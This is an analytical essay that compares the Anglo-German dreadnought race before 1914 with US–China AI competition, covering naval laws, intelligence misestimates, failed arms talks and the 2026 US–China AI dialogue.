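# The Anglo-German Dreadnought Race as an Analogy for US–China AI Competition

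## Tirpitz's Navy Laws, HMS Dreadnought and the building race

The Anglo-German naval race ran from 1898, when Germany began to build a battle fleet with Britain in mind, to the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. Germany wanted the leading sea power to treat it as an equal, and Britain answered by building more ships. This was an arms race, in which two or more rivals build up armed strength in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) cite the race for opposite purposes. Some conclude that a leading power must stay ahead, and put the United States in Britain's place and China in Germany's. Others take it as a warning, since the two rivals ended up at war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the second view, and argues that an AI race shares with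 older arms races the dangers of being overtaken and of setting off a war. *The legacy of Admiral von Tirpitz* (Pizzolo, 2021) compares the two countries' navies, and argues that China is following the German plan of those years by building a regional fleet meant to hold off a stronger navy.

### Food and the two-power standard

By 1900 Britain imported about 58% of the calories its people ate, and Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, estimates that the country held three to six months' supply of food at any one time. An enemy who controlled the surrounding seas could defeat Britain without landing a soldier. For this reason, British governments from 1889 held to the two-power standard, the rule that the Royal Navy should at least equal the next two largest navies combined, which were then the French and the Russian. Navies compared themselves by capital ships, the largest class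 of warship (battleships and, later, battlecruisers). Skold counts 39 first-rate British capital ships and 8 German ones in 1898.

A navy able to keep Britain's sea lanes open could also close Germany's. In 1897 the Foreign Office warned the German ambassador that interference in the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa, might bring war and a blockade. Political scientists call this kind of situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond. The term only partly fits the German side, though. The June 1897 memorandum that started the German programme hardly explains why Britain had become the main enemy, and Skold finds that prestige, colonies and domestic politics motivated the fleet at least as much as fear did.

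### The five laws

The memorandum came from Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral whom Kaiser Wilhelm II put in charge of naval procurement that year. He wanted the size of the fleet written into law. The Reichstag, Germany's parliament, controlled military budgets and could otherwise have trimmed the shipbuilding programme every spring. A law that fixed the number of ships and the age for replacing each one left the Reichstag much less room to make cuts.

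- 1898: 19 battleships, in two squadrons of eight with a flagship and two in reserve. Twelve already existed, so the yards had seven to build.
- 1900: 38 battleships, in four squadrons of eight with two flagships and four in reserve, plus 14 large cruisers. The building would take until 1917. The bill passed easily, because British warships had just stopped German steamers off Africa during the Boer War.
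- 1906: six more large cruisers, and a decision to build all new capital ships on the model of HMS Dreadnought. 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) gives the rate as three large ships a year.
- 1908: no increase in the final size of the fleet, but a battleship's service life fell from 25 years to 20, and the rate rose to four a year for the next four years.
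- 1912: three more battleships, for a total of 41, after talks with Britain had failed.

The 1908 law mattered a great deal, though it looks the most harmless of the Navy Laws. It cut the service life of battleships from 25 years to 20. By then the fleet set by law was 38 battleships and 20 large cruisers, or 58 capital ships. Replacing each ship after 20 years meant building an average of 2.9 a year indefinitely, up from about 2.5 under the old rule. Tirpitz had come close to a permanent rate of three ships a year that no future Reichstag would need to approve.

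### The risk theory

Tirpitz may privately have hoped for equality with Britain, but his stated minimum was two German capital ships for every three British ones in the North Sea. The argument that a weaker fleet would be enough is known as the risk theory.

1. Britain has an empire to guard, so it can keep only part of its navy in the North Sea.
2. Germany keeps nearly all of its fleet there, and builds until it has two-thirds of the British number.
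3. In a battle at those odds Britain would probably win, but with heavy losses.
4. The surviving British fleet would be too weak to face France and Russia.
5. British ministers can see this coming, so they avoid the battle and give Germany more of what it wants overseas.

The 1900 law provided for 38 battleships. At a ratio of two German ships to three British, the corresponding British force would be 57 battleships in the North Sea alone. In 1898 Britain's entire first-rate fleet, spread from the Channel to China, had 39. If Britain nevertheless assembled 57 and fought until the German fleet was destroyed, losing one ship for every two it sank would leave it with 38, and losing one for every one it sank would leave it with 19. The surviving ships would then have to guard the Mediterranean, the Atlantic trade and the route to India against two navies that had not fought.

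Tirpitz's theory depended on France and Russia staying hostile to Britain, but neither did. In 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial quarrels in the Entente Cordiale, in which France left Egypt to Britain and Britain left Morocco to France. Japan, a British ally since 1902, destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1904 and 1905. Britain came to terms with Russia in 1907.

Tirpitz had counted on the Royal Navy staying scattered, but Admiral Sir John Fisher, its professional head from 1904, roughly doubled the force in home waters. He retired obsolete ships, cut the Mediterranean Fleet and all but disbanded the fleet in China. Tirpitz had also expected the British to blockade the German coast from close in, but by 1914 they planned to close the exits of the North Sea instead, too far away for German battleships to operate for long.

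Britain could also finance the race more easily. Its 1909 budget raised new taxes to pay for both battleships and old-age pensions. Germany also had to pay for Europe's largest army, and it relied on indirect taxes because the landowning nobility would not accept the inheritance tax that a long race required. British yards also built ships more cheaply.

Historians dispute how much of this was a response to Germany. According to 1914-1918-Online, worries about France and Russia and tight budgets drove British naval policy until well after 1906. Skold grants that Fisher's redeployment began at least partly to save money. On that reading Tirpitz was partly unlucky, though his plan needed a lot of luck because it took until 1917 and relied throughout on other countries' quarrels.

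### The danger zone

The risk theory assumed a finished fleet. While the German fleet was large enough to alarm Britain but too small to hurt it, it would invite attack, and Tirpitz called this period the danger zone. He first expected to be through it by 1905, but shortly before the war he was saying 1915.

German leaders feared a British attack on their fleet, remembering 1807, when the British attacked Copenhagen to put the fleet of neutral Denmark out of action. The fear had some basis, because Fisher took office willing to destroy the German fleet before it grew. He said so again during the Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, though no British government acted on the idea. Around the end of 1904, rumours of a British strike were strong enough that the German ambassador to London had to calm the Kaiser in person.

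The worry shaped German diplomacy. Tirpitz asked for a conciliatory line towards Britain and no colonial confrontations, and he opposed closer ties with Russia in case they provoked the attack. The fleet was supposed to give Germany more freedom to act abroad, but building it meant avoiding confrontation for a decade or more. Wilhelm nevertheless went to Tangier in 1905 and challenged France over Morocco.

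### HMS Dreadnought

Britain laid the keel of HMS Dreadnought in October 1905 and launched the ship in February 1906. Skold gives the building time as 12 months. German yards needed 42 months for a capital ship, or 35 if they hurried.

A typical battleship of the time carried four heavy guns and several kinds of lighter ones. Dreadnought had ten heavy guns, all 12-inch, in five turrets. Fisher believed that future battles would be won by the fleet that could hit from beyond the enemy's range, so he wanted as many long-range guns as a hull could carry and enough speed to choose the distance. Steam turbines replaced the older piston engines and gave the ship a speed of 21 knots. Earlier battleships were nominally capable of 18 or 19 knots but reached about 14 in practice. Dreadnought cost only £181,000 more than the previous design, out of a naval budget of £31 million. Battleships of the new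 type became known as dreadnoughts. Fisher's battlecruisers, beginning with HMS Invincible, carried eight guns of the same size and sacrificed armour to reach about 26 knots.

Critics have long argued that Britain threw away its own lead by building HMS Dreadnought. Britain had far more old battleships than anyone else, and the new ship made all of them obsolete at once, so Germany could start again almost level. The ratios give this argument some support. In 1898 Britain had nearly five first-rate capital ships for each German one, but from 1906 to 1915 the average was about 1.7 by Skold's count.

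But Britain would have lost its five-to-one advantage anyway. Germany had been adding battleships since 1898, and other navies were moving towards the same design as Dreadnought. The US Congress authorised two all-big-gun battleships in March 1905, before Britain laid down Dreadnought. If Britain had waited, another navy might have built the first such ship and made Britain's older battleships obsolete just the same. Germany also lost time. Tirpitz nearly resigned, then had to suspend his programme while his designers worked out a reply. His new ships cost about twice as much as his old ones and were too big for the Kiel Canal, which linked Germany's two coasts. The widened canal was not ready until June 1914.

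Only the existing ships lost value, then, and they did not lose all of it. Osborne (2014), in *Naval Warfare*, counts 40 older battleships still in the Royal Navy in 1914, some of which guarded the Channel crossing to France. The slipways, gun works, designers and tax revenue kept their value because dreadnoughts needed the same things as earlier battleships, only more of them. After 1906 Britain's lead was mainly in how fast it could build, and a government that wanted to save money could let that lead shrink in a single budget.

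The table counts capital ships by the annual budget under which each side ordered them. The yearly figures are reconstructed from the known ship classes and can be checked by comparing their sum with the published totals. They include three ships that Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for, but not the German large cruiser Blücher, whose guns were too small.

| Budget year | Britain | Germany | Running total |
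|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 4 | 0 | 4 to 0 |
| 1906 | 3 | 2 | 7 to 2 |
| 1907 | 3 | 3 | 10 to 5 |
| 1908 | 2 | 4 | 12 to 9 |
| 1909 | 10 | 4 | 22 to 13 |
| 1910 | 5 | 4 | 27 to 17 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 | 32 to 21 |
| 1912 | 5 | 2 | 37 to 23 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 | 42 to 26 |
| In service, August 1914 | 31 | 20 | |
| In service or building, August 1914 | 45 | 26 | |

The figures for ships in service are Osborne's. Sources that give Britain 29 leave out two Turkish battleships that Britain seized from its own yards as the war began. Those two, and a third ship that Chile had ordered, also account for the difference between 42 and 45, the total that both Osborne and 1914-1918-Online give. For Germany, 1914-1918-Online gives 26 and Osborne gives 28. The difference probably comes from borderline ships, either the Blücher or those of the 1914 budget, which the yards had barely started. Popular tables can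 be more misleading. History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* lists the battleships each side "possessed" and has Germany going from four in 1908 to three in 1909 and one in 1910. These numbers appear to be launches in each year, excluding battlecruisers, rather than the size of the fleet.

Through the 1908 budget Britain had ordered 12 ships to Germany's 9, which makes the panic of 1909 easier to understand, whatever one thinks of the forecasts behind it. Britain restored its margin with ten more ships in the next budget. In August 1914 Germany had 20 ships in service to Britain's 31, or 65%, so it had nearly reached Tirpitz's target ratio of two to three, at least counting whole navies. This ratio did not keep Britain out of the war, because the navies that were supposed to threaten a weakened Britain were by then on its side.

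### Does a new generation of AI models reset a lead?

The dispute over Dreadnought suggests a way to think about leads in AI, though this is an inference from the naval case, not a published finding. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, loses much of its value when a better one appears, as older battleships did in 1906. The AI counterparts of the slipways and gun works are the chips, electricity and staff needed for the next model. Rendall and colleagues describe the past decade of AI as the steady conversion of more data and computing power into better performance. As long as that continues, each generation draws on the same inputs as the last, so whoever has the most of those inputs begins the next generation with an advantage.

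A lead in AI models might last longer than a lead in battleships because, unlike battleships, old models help to build new ones. Rendall and colleagues point to the large role that AI coding agents already have in AI engineering. But a model is also a file that a thief can copy in full, and some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

A true reset would require a method that made the old inputs much less important, such as a way of building AI with few chips. Dreadnought did not do that. The submarine came closer, since it needed neither heavy guns nor the largest slipways, and Fisher considered giving it some of the battleship's work, but both navies kept spending their money on battleships. A country can also have the inputs without fully using them. British yards were about as good in 1908, when the government ordered two ships, as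 in 1909, when it ordered more.

### Preventive attack on an AI programme

Current writing on AI describes a risk similar to Tirpitz's danger zone. If one state seemed about to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), a rival might attack the programme while it still could. In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it would. Nobody has experience of such systems, so policymakers are likely to dismiss them as science fiction. An attack might also fail, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined state's programme. Missiles could hit data centres, but the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

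The same paper also presents the opposing case. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

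The years before 1914 give the doubters some support. Britain had a much stronger navy, a target in known harbours, no nuclear retaliation to fear and an admiral at the top who favoured a strike, yet its governments did not attack. But Britain also had the less drastic option of outbuilding the German fleet. A state does not have that option if it thinks it can no longer catch up and its rival's lead will soon be permanent, so British restraint is weak evidence about what such a state would do.

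Such a state would also have less information about its rival. Naval attachés could count the hulls on a slipway roughly correctly. AI capability is much harder to measure, as Rendall and colleagues stress, so each side may misjudge how close the other is and how long it has left to act. Germany's fear of a British attack shaped its policy for years, though the attack never came. With nuclear weapons, the same mistake could be far more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike might make a government quick to shoot in a crisis.

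## The 1909 naval scare and the 1912 Haldane mission

British attachés could count the ships on German slipways, but in 1909 politicians in London were arguing about how many ships Germany would have three years later. The government's estimate was nearly double the true figure, and the opposition's was higher still. In 1912 Britain and Germany tried to agree on naval limits and failed. The 1909 scare roughly parallels American estimates of Chinese AI progress, and the 1912 negotiations roughly parallel the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing.

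### What Britain saw

In autumn 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was building one more battleship than its approved budget covered. The Schichau yard in Danzig had a contract for a ship that belonged to the 1909 budget, which the Reichstag had not yet voted. The Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, suspected that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. A yard with an early contract could order steel and guns months ahead, and if every yard did so, each year's ships would be ready long before Britain expected them.

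Schichau had asked for the contract early to avoid laying off workers. The yard laid the keel of the ship, the Oldenburg, in March 1909, a month before the budget year began, and the navy took it into service in May 1912. Those 38 months were an ordinary German building time.

Other reports concerned heavy guns and their mountings. These took longer to make than hulls, so a country's gun-making capacity limited how fast it could build battleships. From 1906 H. H. Mulliner, who ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the Admiralty that the German gunmaker Krupp was enlarging its plant. He was right, but a factory may have orders for fewer guns than it can make. Mulliner also stood to gain from new orders, since his firm had built large workshops for gun mountings and the Admiralty had given it little work.

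Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, presented the naval budget to the House of Commons on 16 March 1909. He said Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts (battlecruisers included) by the spring of 1912. Arthur Balfour, who led the Conservative opposition, put the number at 21 and possibly 25. The German government had told London it would have 13, and not before the end of 1912. British ministers passed on Germany's assurance that it was not accelerating construction, but declined to rely on it.

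| German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers | Number |
|---|---|
| McKenna's forecast for spring 1912 | 17 |
| Balfour's forecast for spring 1912 | 21 to 25 |
| In service at the end of March 1912 | 9 |
| In service at the end of 1912 | 13 |

The nine ships in service in March 1912 were those Germany had ordered in its budgets up to 1908. The four from the 1909 budget followed later that year, bringing the total to 13, as Berlin had said. To reach McKenna's 17, the yards would also have had to start the 1910 ships a year early. Balfour's 25 was more than Germany had ordered by then.

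### From four ships to eight

The Admiralty wanted six new ships in the 1909 budget. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Winston Churchill, then at the Board of Trade, wanted no more than four, because the Liberals needed money for the welfare reforms they had promised. Lloyd George warned the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, that Liberal members would revolt over the cost.

Outside the cabinet, by contrast, the Conservatives, the arms industry and the Navy League, a society that campaigned for a bigger fleet, all called for more ships. King Edward VII favoured eight, and a Conservative member of Parliament supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Asquith settled the cabinet quarrel by ordering four ships at once and promising four more by spring 1910 if they proved necessary. In July McKenna announced that they were, by then citing the dreadnoughts that Italy and Austria-Hungary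 were planning more than hidden German building. Churchill later joked that a dispute between four and six had ended in a compromise on eight. Australia and New Zealand each offered a battlecruiser too, bringing the total to ten.

There is a good defence of the decision that does not rely on the false forecasts. Britain had ordered 12 ships up to 1908. Four more would have given it 16 against the 13 that Germany openly planned for the end of 1912, a thin margin for a country that imported most of its food. The second four ships still mattered in August 1914, when Britain had 31 capital ships in service and Germany had 20. Without them Britain would have had 27, and its lead in home waters would have been about 23 to 19, because both sides also had ships in the Mediterranean and the Pacific.

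Building too few dreadnoughts was also a more serious mistake than building too many. Four unnecessary ships would have wasted about £8 million, while a shortage of four might have lost Britain control of the sea, and with it the food supply. This was a sound reason to build some extra ships as a precaution, but it would have supported twelve as readily as eight. It was also no reason to believe a bad estimate. A government that accepted Berlin's figure of 13 could have ordered the same ships at the same time and told Parliament that they were a precaution.

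### Has China caught up?

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* in July 2026, just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In April, the US government's AI testing centre had put the newest model from DeepSeek, another Chinese firm, about eight months behind the leading American systems.

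The evidence supported a narrower claim than the headline made. Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. It therefore led on one task and trailed by some weeks on others. The April and July figures also concern different companies and different tests, so they do not show that an eight-month gap closed in three months. Axios also noted that the American firms had newer systems on the way, which could restore some of their lead.

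They did restore some of it. By early December Moonshot's strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models (those whose files anyone may download) on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). But the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the strongest American ones. The gap in chips looks much larger. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

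In 1909 the British got a forecast for three years ahead wrong. In 2026 estimates differed even about the present, placing China anywhere from level with the United States to twelve months behind. The gap is hard to measure partly because it changes whenever either side releases a model, so a measurement made the day after a Chinese release will overstate China's position. It is also hard because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much Kimi K3 relied on American work. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. If the accusation is right, China's position close behind the United States may be weak evidence that it could take the lead.

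Governments act on such estimates, and their actions become evidence. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes this cycle using DeepSeek's R1, a model from January 2025. American export controls led the chipmaker Nvidia to design a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained R1 on it. A US House committee treated R1 as evidence of a leak in the controls and a reason to tighten them. Chinese state media treated it as proof that the blockade had failed and that China should rely on its own firms.

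The defence of Britain's reaction in 1909, that overestimating a rival is the less harmful mistake, applies much less clearly to China and AI. Besides defeat and war, Rendall and colleagues describe a third danger of racing, that developers in a hurry neglect safety and lose control of the systems they build. A surplus dreadnought cost Britain money and lost it some German goodwill, but it posed no such danger to Britain.

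### Who says China is racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, disputes a more basic claim than the size of the gap, namely that China is racing the United States to superintelligence for a decisive strategic advantage. He and three colleagues trace how American technology companies, and people close to them, spread that idea. One of the colleagues sets out the case in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

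Some of the evidence concerns what companies gained. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work), and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official came to see this as a sales pitch. Scale AI, whose chief executive told Congress that China was outspending America three to one on AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every request, including one for looser copyright rules.

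However, the companies disagreed about export controls on chips. Anthropic used the race to argue for stricter controls, while Nvidia used it to argue against them. Nvidia argued that America wins when the world uses American hardware.

China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get AI into factories and services, and China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national project to build AGI would require. Funding is also smaller. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese firm Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI.

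The same article contains much of the evidence against this reading. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths" for general AI, though without committing to one. The low spending and scattered computing power don't reveal much about China's intentions, because they would look much the same whether it could not race or did not want to. China has few advanced chips because the United States restricts them, and Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI observes that a bet on sheer computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs in that position.

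Talk of a race also comes from China. Liu and Widder found that China's official news agency presented DeepSeek's success as the moment China took the lead. Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, conclude more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore strong on how companies used the story and weaker on what China will do next. The comparison with Mulliner is useful, though inferred. His interest in gun orders was a reason to check his claim about Krupp, and the claim about the plant held up but the conclusion about ships did not. The larger difference is that Britain knew in 1909 that Germany was building a fleet against it. The programme was in a published law, and only its speed was in doubt, whereas the existence of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence is disputed.

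### Haldane in Berlin

By 1912 both governments wanted to spend less on the naval race. Britain's Liberals had welfare reforms to pay for, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had an army to strengthen. Ernest Cassel, a London financier, and Albert Ballin, who ran the Hamburg-America shipping line, opened the contact. On 29 January Cassel brought a British memorandum to Berlin. Under its terms, Germany would accept British superiority at sea and would not enlarge its naval programme, and if possible would shrink it. In return Britain would help with German colonial ambitions, and each country would promise not to join aggressive plans against the other.

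Bethmann Hollweg most wanted Britain to promise neutrality, because Germany expected to face both France and Russia in any large war. Britain's priority was limiting the German fleet, but Admiral Tirpitz had already won the Kaiser's approval for a further Navy Law. The Kaiser announced it in vague terms just as Haldane arrived.

Britain sent Richard Haldane, its war minister, who arrived in Berlin on 8 February under cover of university business. Bethmann Hollweg first proposed that each country stay neutral in any war the other fought. Haldane refused, because Germany could then have destroyed France while Britain looked on. The next day Tirpitz offered only to start the first of his extra battleships in 1913 instead of 1912. Haldane went home with a copy of the new naval law, which he had not read. The Admiralty read it and found that it provided for three more battleships and thousands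 of extra sailors, enough to keep a third squadron ready for battle all year round.

The two sides spent March exchanging drafts. The German draft bound each country to "benevolent neutrality" if the other became involved in a war in which it could not be called the aggressor. In the British draft, Britain promised not to make an unprovoked attack on Germany or join any combination for that purpose. Both governments had in mind a war in which Russia mobilised against Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and Germany then fought Russia and Russia's ally France. Under the German draft, Germany could claim that it was not the aggressor, and Britain would have to stay neutral even if France were being defeated. The British draft would let Britain intervene, since defending France would not be an unprovoked attack on Germany. The German ambassador proposed adding to the British draft that Britain would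 stay neutral if a war were forced on Germany, but the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused.

Asquith complained privately that Germany wanted a promise Britain could not give and made no solid offer in exchange. Niall Ferguson, in *The Pity of War* (1998), puts more of the blame on British inflexibility. The two views are compatible. Britain was already ahead and could afford to stay there, so it had little to gain from a slightly smaller German fleet and would not give up its freedom to help France to get one. Tirpitz would not give up a programme he had spent fourteen years writing into law.

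### A holiday and a ratio

Germany published the new law in March 1912, and the Reichstag passed it in May. Churchill, who now ran the navy, had already responded that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany under the existing German programme, and would build two ships for every one Germany added.

In the same speech he proposed a building holiday. Germany planned three capital ships for 1913 and Britain would answer with five, so if both skipped the year, Germany would save the cost of three ships and face five fewer British ones. He raised the idea again in 1913. Germany turned it down. German critics objected, among other things, that idle yards would have to dismiss their workers, the same worry that had led to Schichau's early contract in 1908. A holiday would also have left Britain's lead in place.

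Britain and Germany came closest to an agreement in February 1913, without a treaty, when Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British ships to 10 German, close to Churchill's 60% margin. Over the whole race, up to the 1913 budgets, Britain ordered 42 ships and Germany 26, a ratio of 16.2 to 10. Diplomacy probably deserves little credit for this, because Germany was moving money to its army by then and the ratio mostly described what each side had already decided to build.

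### The talks of 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Before the summit, economic officials from the two countries met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The summit's outcome was modest. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two things but called AI "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have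 to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would go further than the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the United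 States opposed global regulation of AI.

The comparison between these talks and Haldane's is this report's own inference. In 1912 Germany would reduce its naval programme only if Britain promised neutrality, and the negotiation failed over that demand. In 2026 neither government announced a political condition, but neither announced a limit on models, chips or data centres either. Bessent stressed that the understanding about military decisions had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. That separation probably made the understanding easier to reach, but it also means the negotiators have not yet faced the problem that defeated Haldane. If Washington ever asks China to limit its models, China could ask in return for an end to the chip controls or for a concession on Taiwan, which Xi raised at the same meeting.

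The United States would then have Britain's reasons for refusing to make concessions. It is ahead, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened the chip controls again. But the United States has a motive for limits that Britain lacked. German battleships threatened only Germany's enemies, whereas an AI system that escaped its developers' control in either country could harm both. The strength of that motive depends on whether the leaders believe in the danger, and Trump's remarks on regulation suggest that he cares less about it than about keeping the lead.

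Verification was the easy part in 1912. A capital ship took two or three years to build in a yard that a foreign attaché could visit or watch, so either side would have noticed a breach of Churchill's proposed naval holiday long before the ship could fight. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is much harder to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not. Large data centres are easier to find, so counting computing power is the closest AI equivalent to counting warships. The count would also have to include computing power in other countries. AsiaOne reports that the November controls also apply to data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent the chips they are not allowed to buy.

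## Whether the naval race caused the First World War

In February 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept Britain's lead in battleships, and eighteen months later the two countries were at war. People who cite the naval race as a warning usually assume that it helped cause that war. Historians disagree, partly because "cause" could mean that the race started the war, that it brought Britain into a war other countries started, or that it made the war larger. There is little evidence that the race started the war, but there is better evidence that it helped bring Britain in, and Britain's entry certainly made the war larger.

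Paul Kennedy's *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980) is the best-known account of how the two countries became enemies. It begins in 1860 and follows the growth of German industry and Germany's wish for a place in the world to match its new wealth. Britain already had the empire and trade it wanted, so it stood to lose from any change. Kennedy saw the fleet as a product of this rivalry, but one that made it much worse, because a large German fleet in the North Sea could threaten Britain itself.

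### A war that began in the Balkans

The crisis of July 1914 was about Austria-Hungary's conflict with Serbia, not battleships. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, Germany promised its support, and Russia mobilised to protect Serbia. Germany's plan for fighting Russia began with an attack on Russia's ally France, by way of Belgium. A British squadron was on a friendly visit to the German fleet at Kiel when the news from Sarajevo arrived.

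Relations between Britain and Germany had improved since 1912. They worked together to keep Austria-Hungary and Russia out of the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and by summer 1914 they had settled most of their differences over a German railway to Baghdad. Niall Ferguson's *The Pity of War* treats the naval race as finished by then, because Germany could not afford to continue it. Britain had also won two earlier naval races, against France in the mid-nineteenth century and against France and Russia together from the 1880s, and neither led to war between the rivals.

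David Stevenson emphasises armies rather than navies in *Arms Races in International Politics* (edited by Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016). The six European great powers raised their military spending by about 50% between 1908 and 1913, and he attributes most of the increase to land forces. Russia, which Japan had beaten in 1905, reorganised its army in 1910 so that it could mobilise faster. Germany passed army laws in 1912 and 1913. France responded by extending conscription from two years to three, and Russia gave final approval to a large expansion of its army on 7 July 1914, nine days after Franz Ferdinand's assassination.

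These programmes gave Germany a reason to fight soon. In 1914 its generals considered their army ready, while the French army was short of heavy artillery and full of new conscripts. By 1917 or 1918 new railways would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30% faster. Germany was already in deficit and would struggle to pay for another round of spending. France and Russia had each backed down in earlier crises but now felt strong enough to risk a war. Stevenson thinks the war would not have happened without the land race, though the race alone does not explain it.

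He supports this by comparing 1914 with two earlier land arms races. The one between France and Prussia ended in war in 1870, but the one among the continental powers from 1887 to 1893 did not. Before the wars of 1870 and 1914, leaders expected the military balance to turn against them soon. In 1893 Germany and Austria-Hungary were still stronger than France and Russia, and the balance was fairly stable. Three cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that an approaching change in the balance is more dangerous than the amount of arming.

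The naval historian Matthew Seligmann finds a similar moment in the naval race in his chapter of Mahnken and colleagues' collection. When Tirpitz expected to win the race, he needed years of peace to finish his fleet. Once he was losing, he became more belligerent, and in October 1913 he said it would be "more honourable" for a great nation to fight and perhaps go down than to give up its future. He did not want war before the widened Kiel Canal opened in summer 1914, and from 1915 Britain's new ships would increase its lead. War came almost exactly between those dates. The match is striking but proves little, since an assassination determined the timing and Tirpitz was on holiday for most of July. The chancellor and the generals mattered more, and they were mainly worried about Russia.

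Dirk Bönker, writing for 1914-1918-Online, agrees that the race did not cause the decision for war. But he argues that losing the race contributed to German leaders' panic about their country's future, and that they would not have taken such risks in July 1914 without that panic. This is plausible, but the growth of the Russian army would have given them reason to panic even without a naval race.

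In his foreword to Skold's book, Phillip Karber writes that one of the most powerful lessons of the race is that Britain won it and still had to go to war. But if the war began over Serbia and the balance between armies, winning the naval race could hardly have prevented it.

### How Britain came in

The naval race had more to do with Britain's entry. In 1912 the Admiralty brought battleships home from the Mediterranean to face the German fleet, and that autumn France moved its Atlantic squadron from Brest to the Mediterranean. The French could now guard the route their troops would take from Algeria, while the Royal Navy guarded the Channel. The governments signed no treaty, and in November Grey and Paul Cambon, the French ambassador, exchanged letters stating that the position of the fleets was "not based upon an engagement to co-operate in war". But France no longer had a strong fleet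 of its own to defend its northern coast.

On 2 August 1914, with Germany and France about to fight, the British cabinet had to decide whether to defend the French coast. Many ministers wanted to stay out of the war, but they let Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, promise that the British fleet would protect French coasts and shipping if the German fleet came into the Channel or through the North Sea to attack them. John Burns, the trade minister, resigned over the promise. The next day Grey told the House of Commons that France had left its coast undefended because it trusted Britain.

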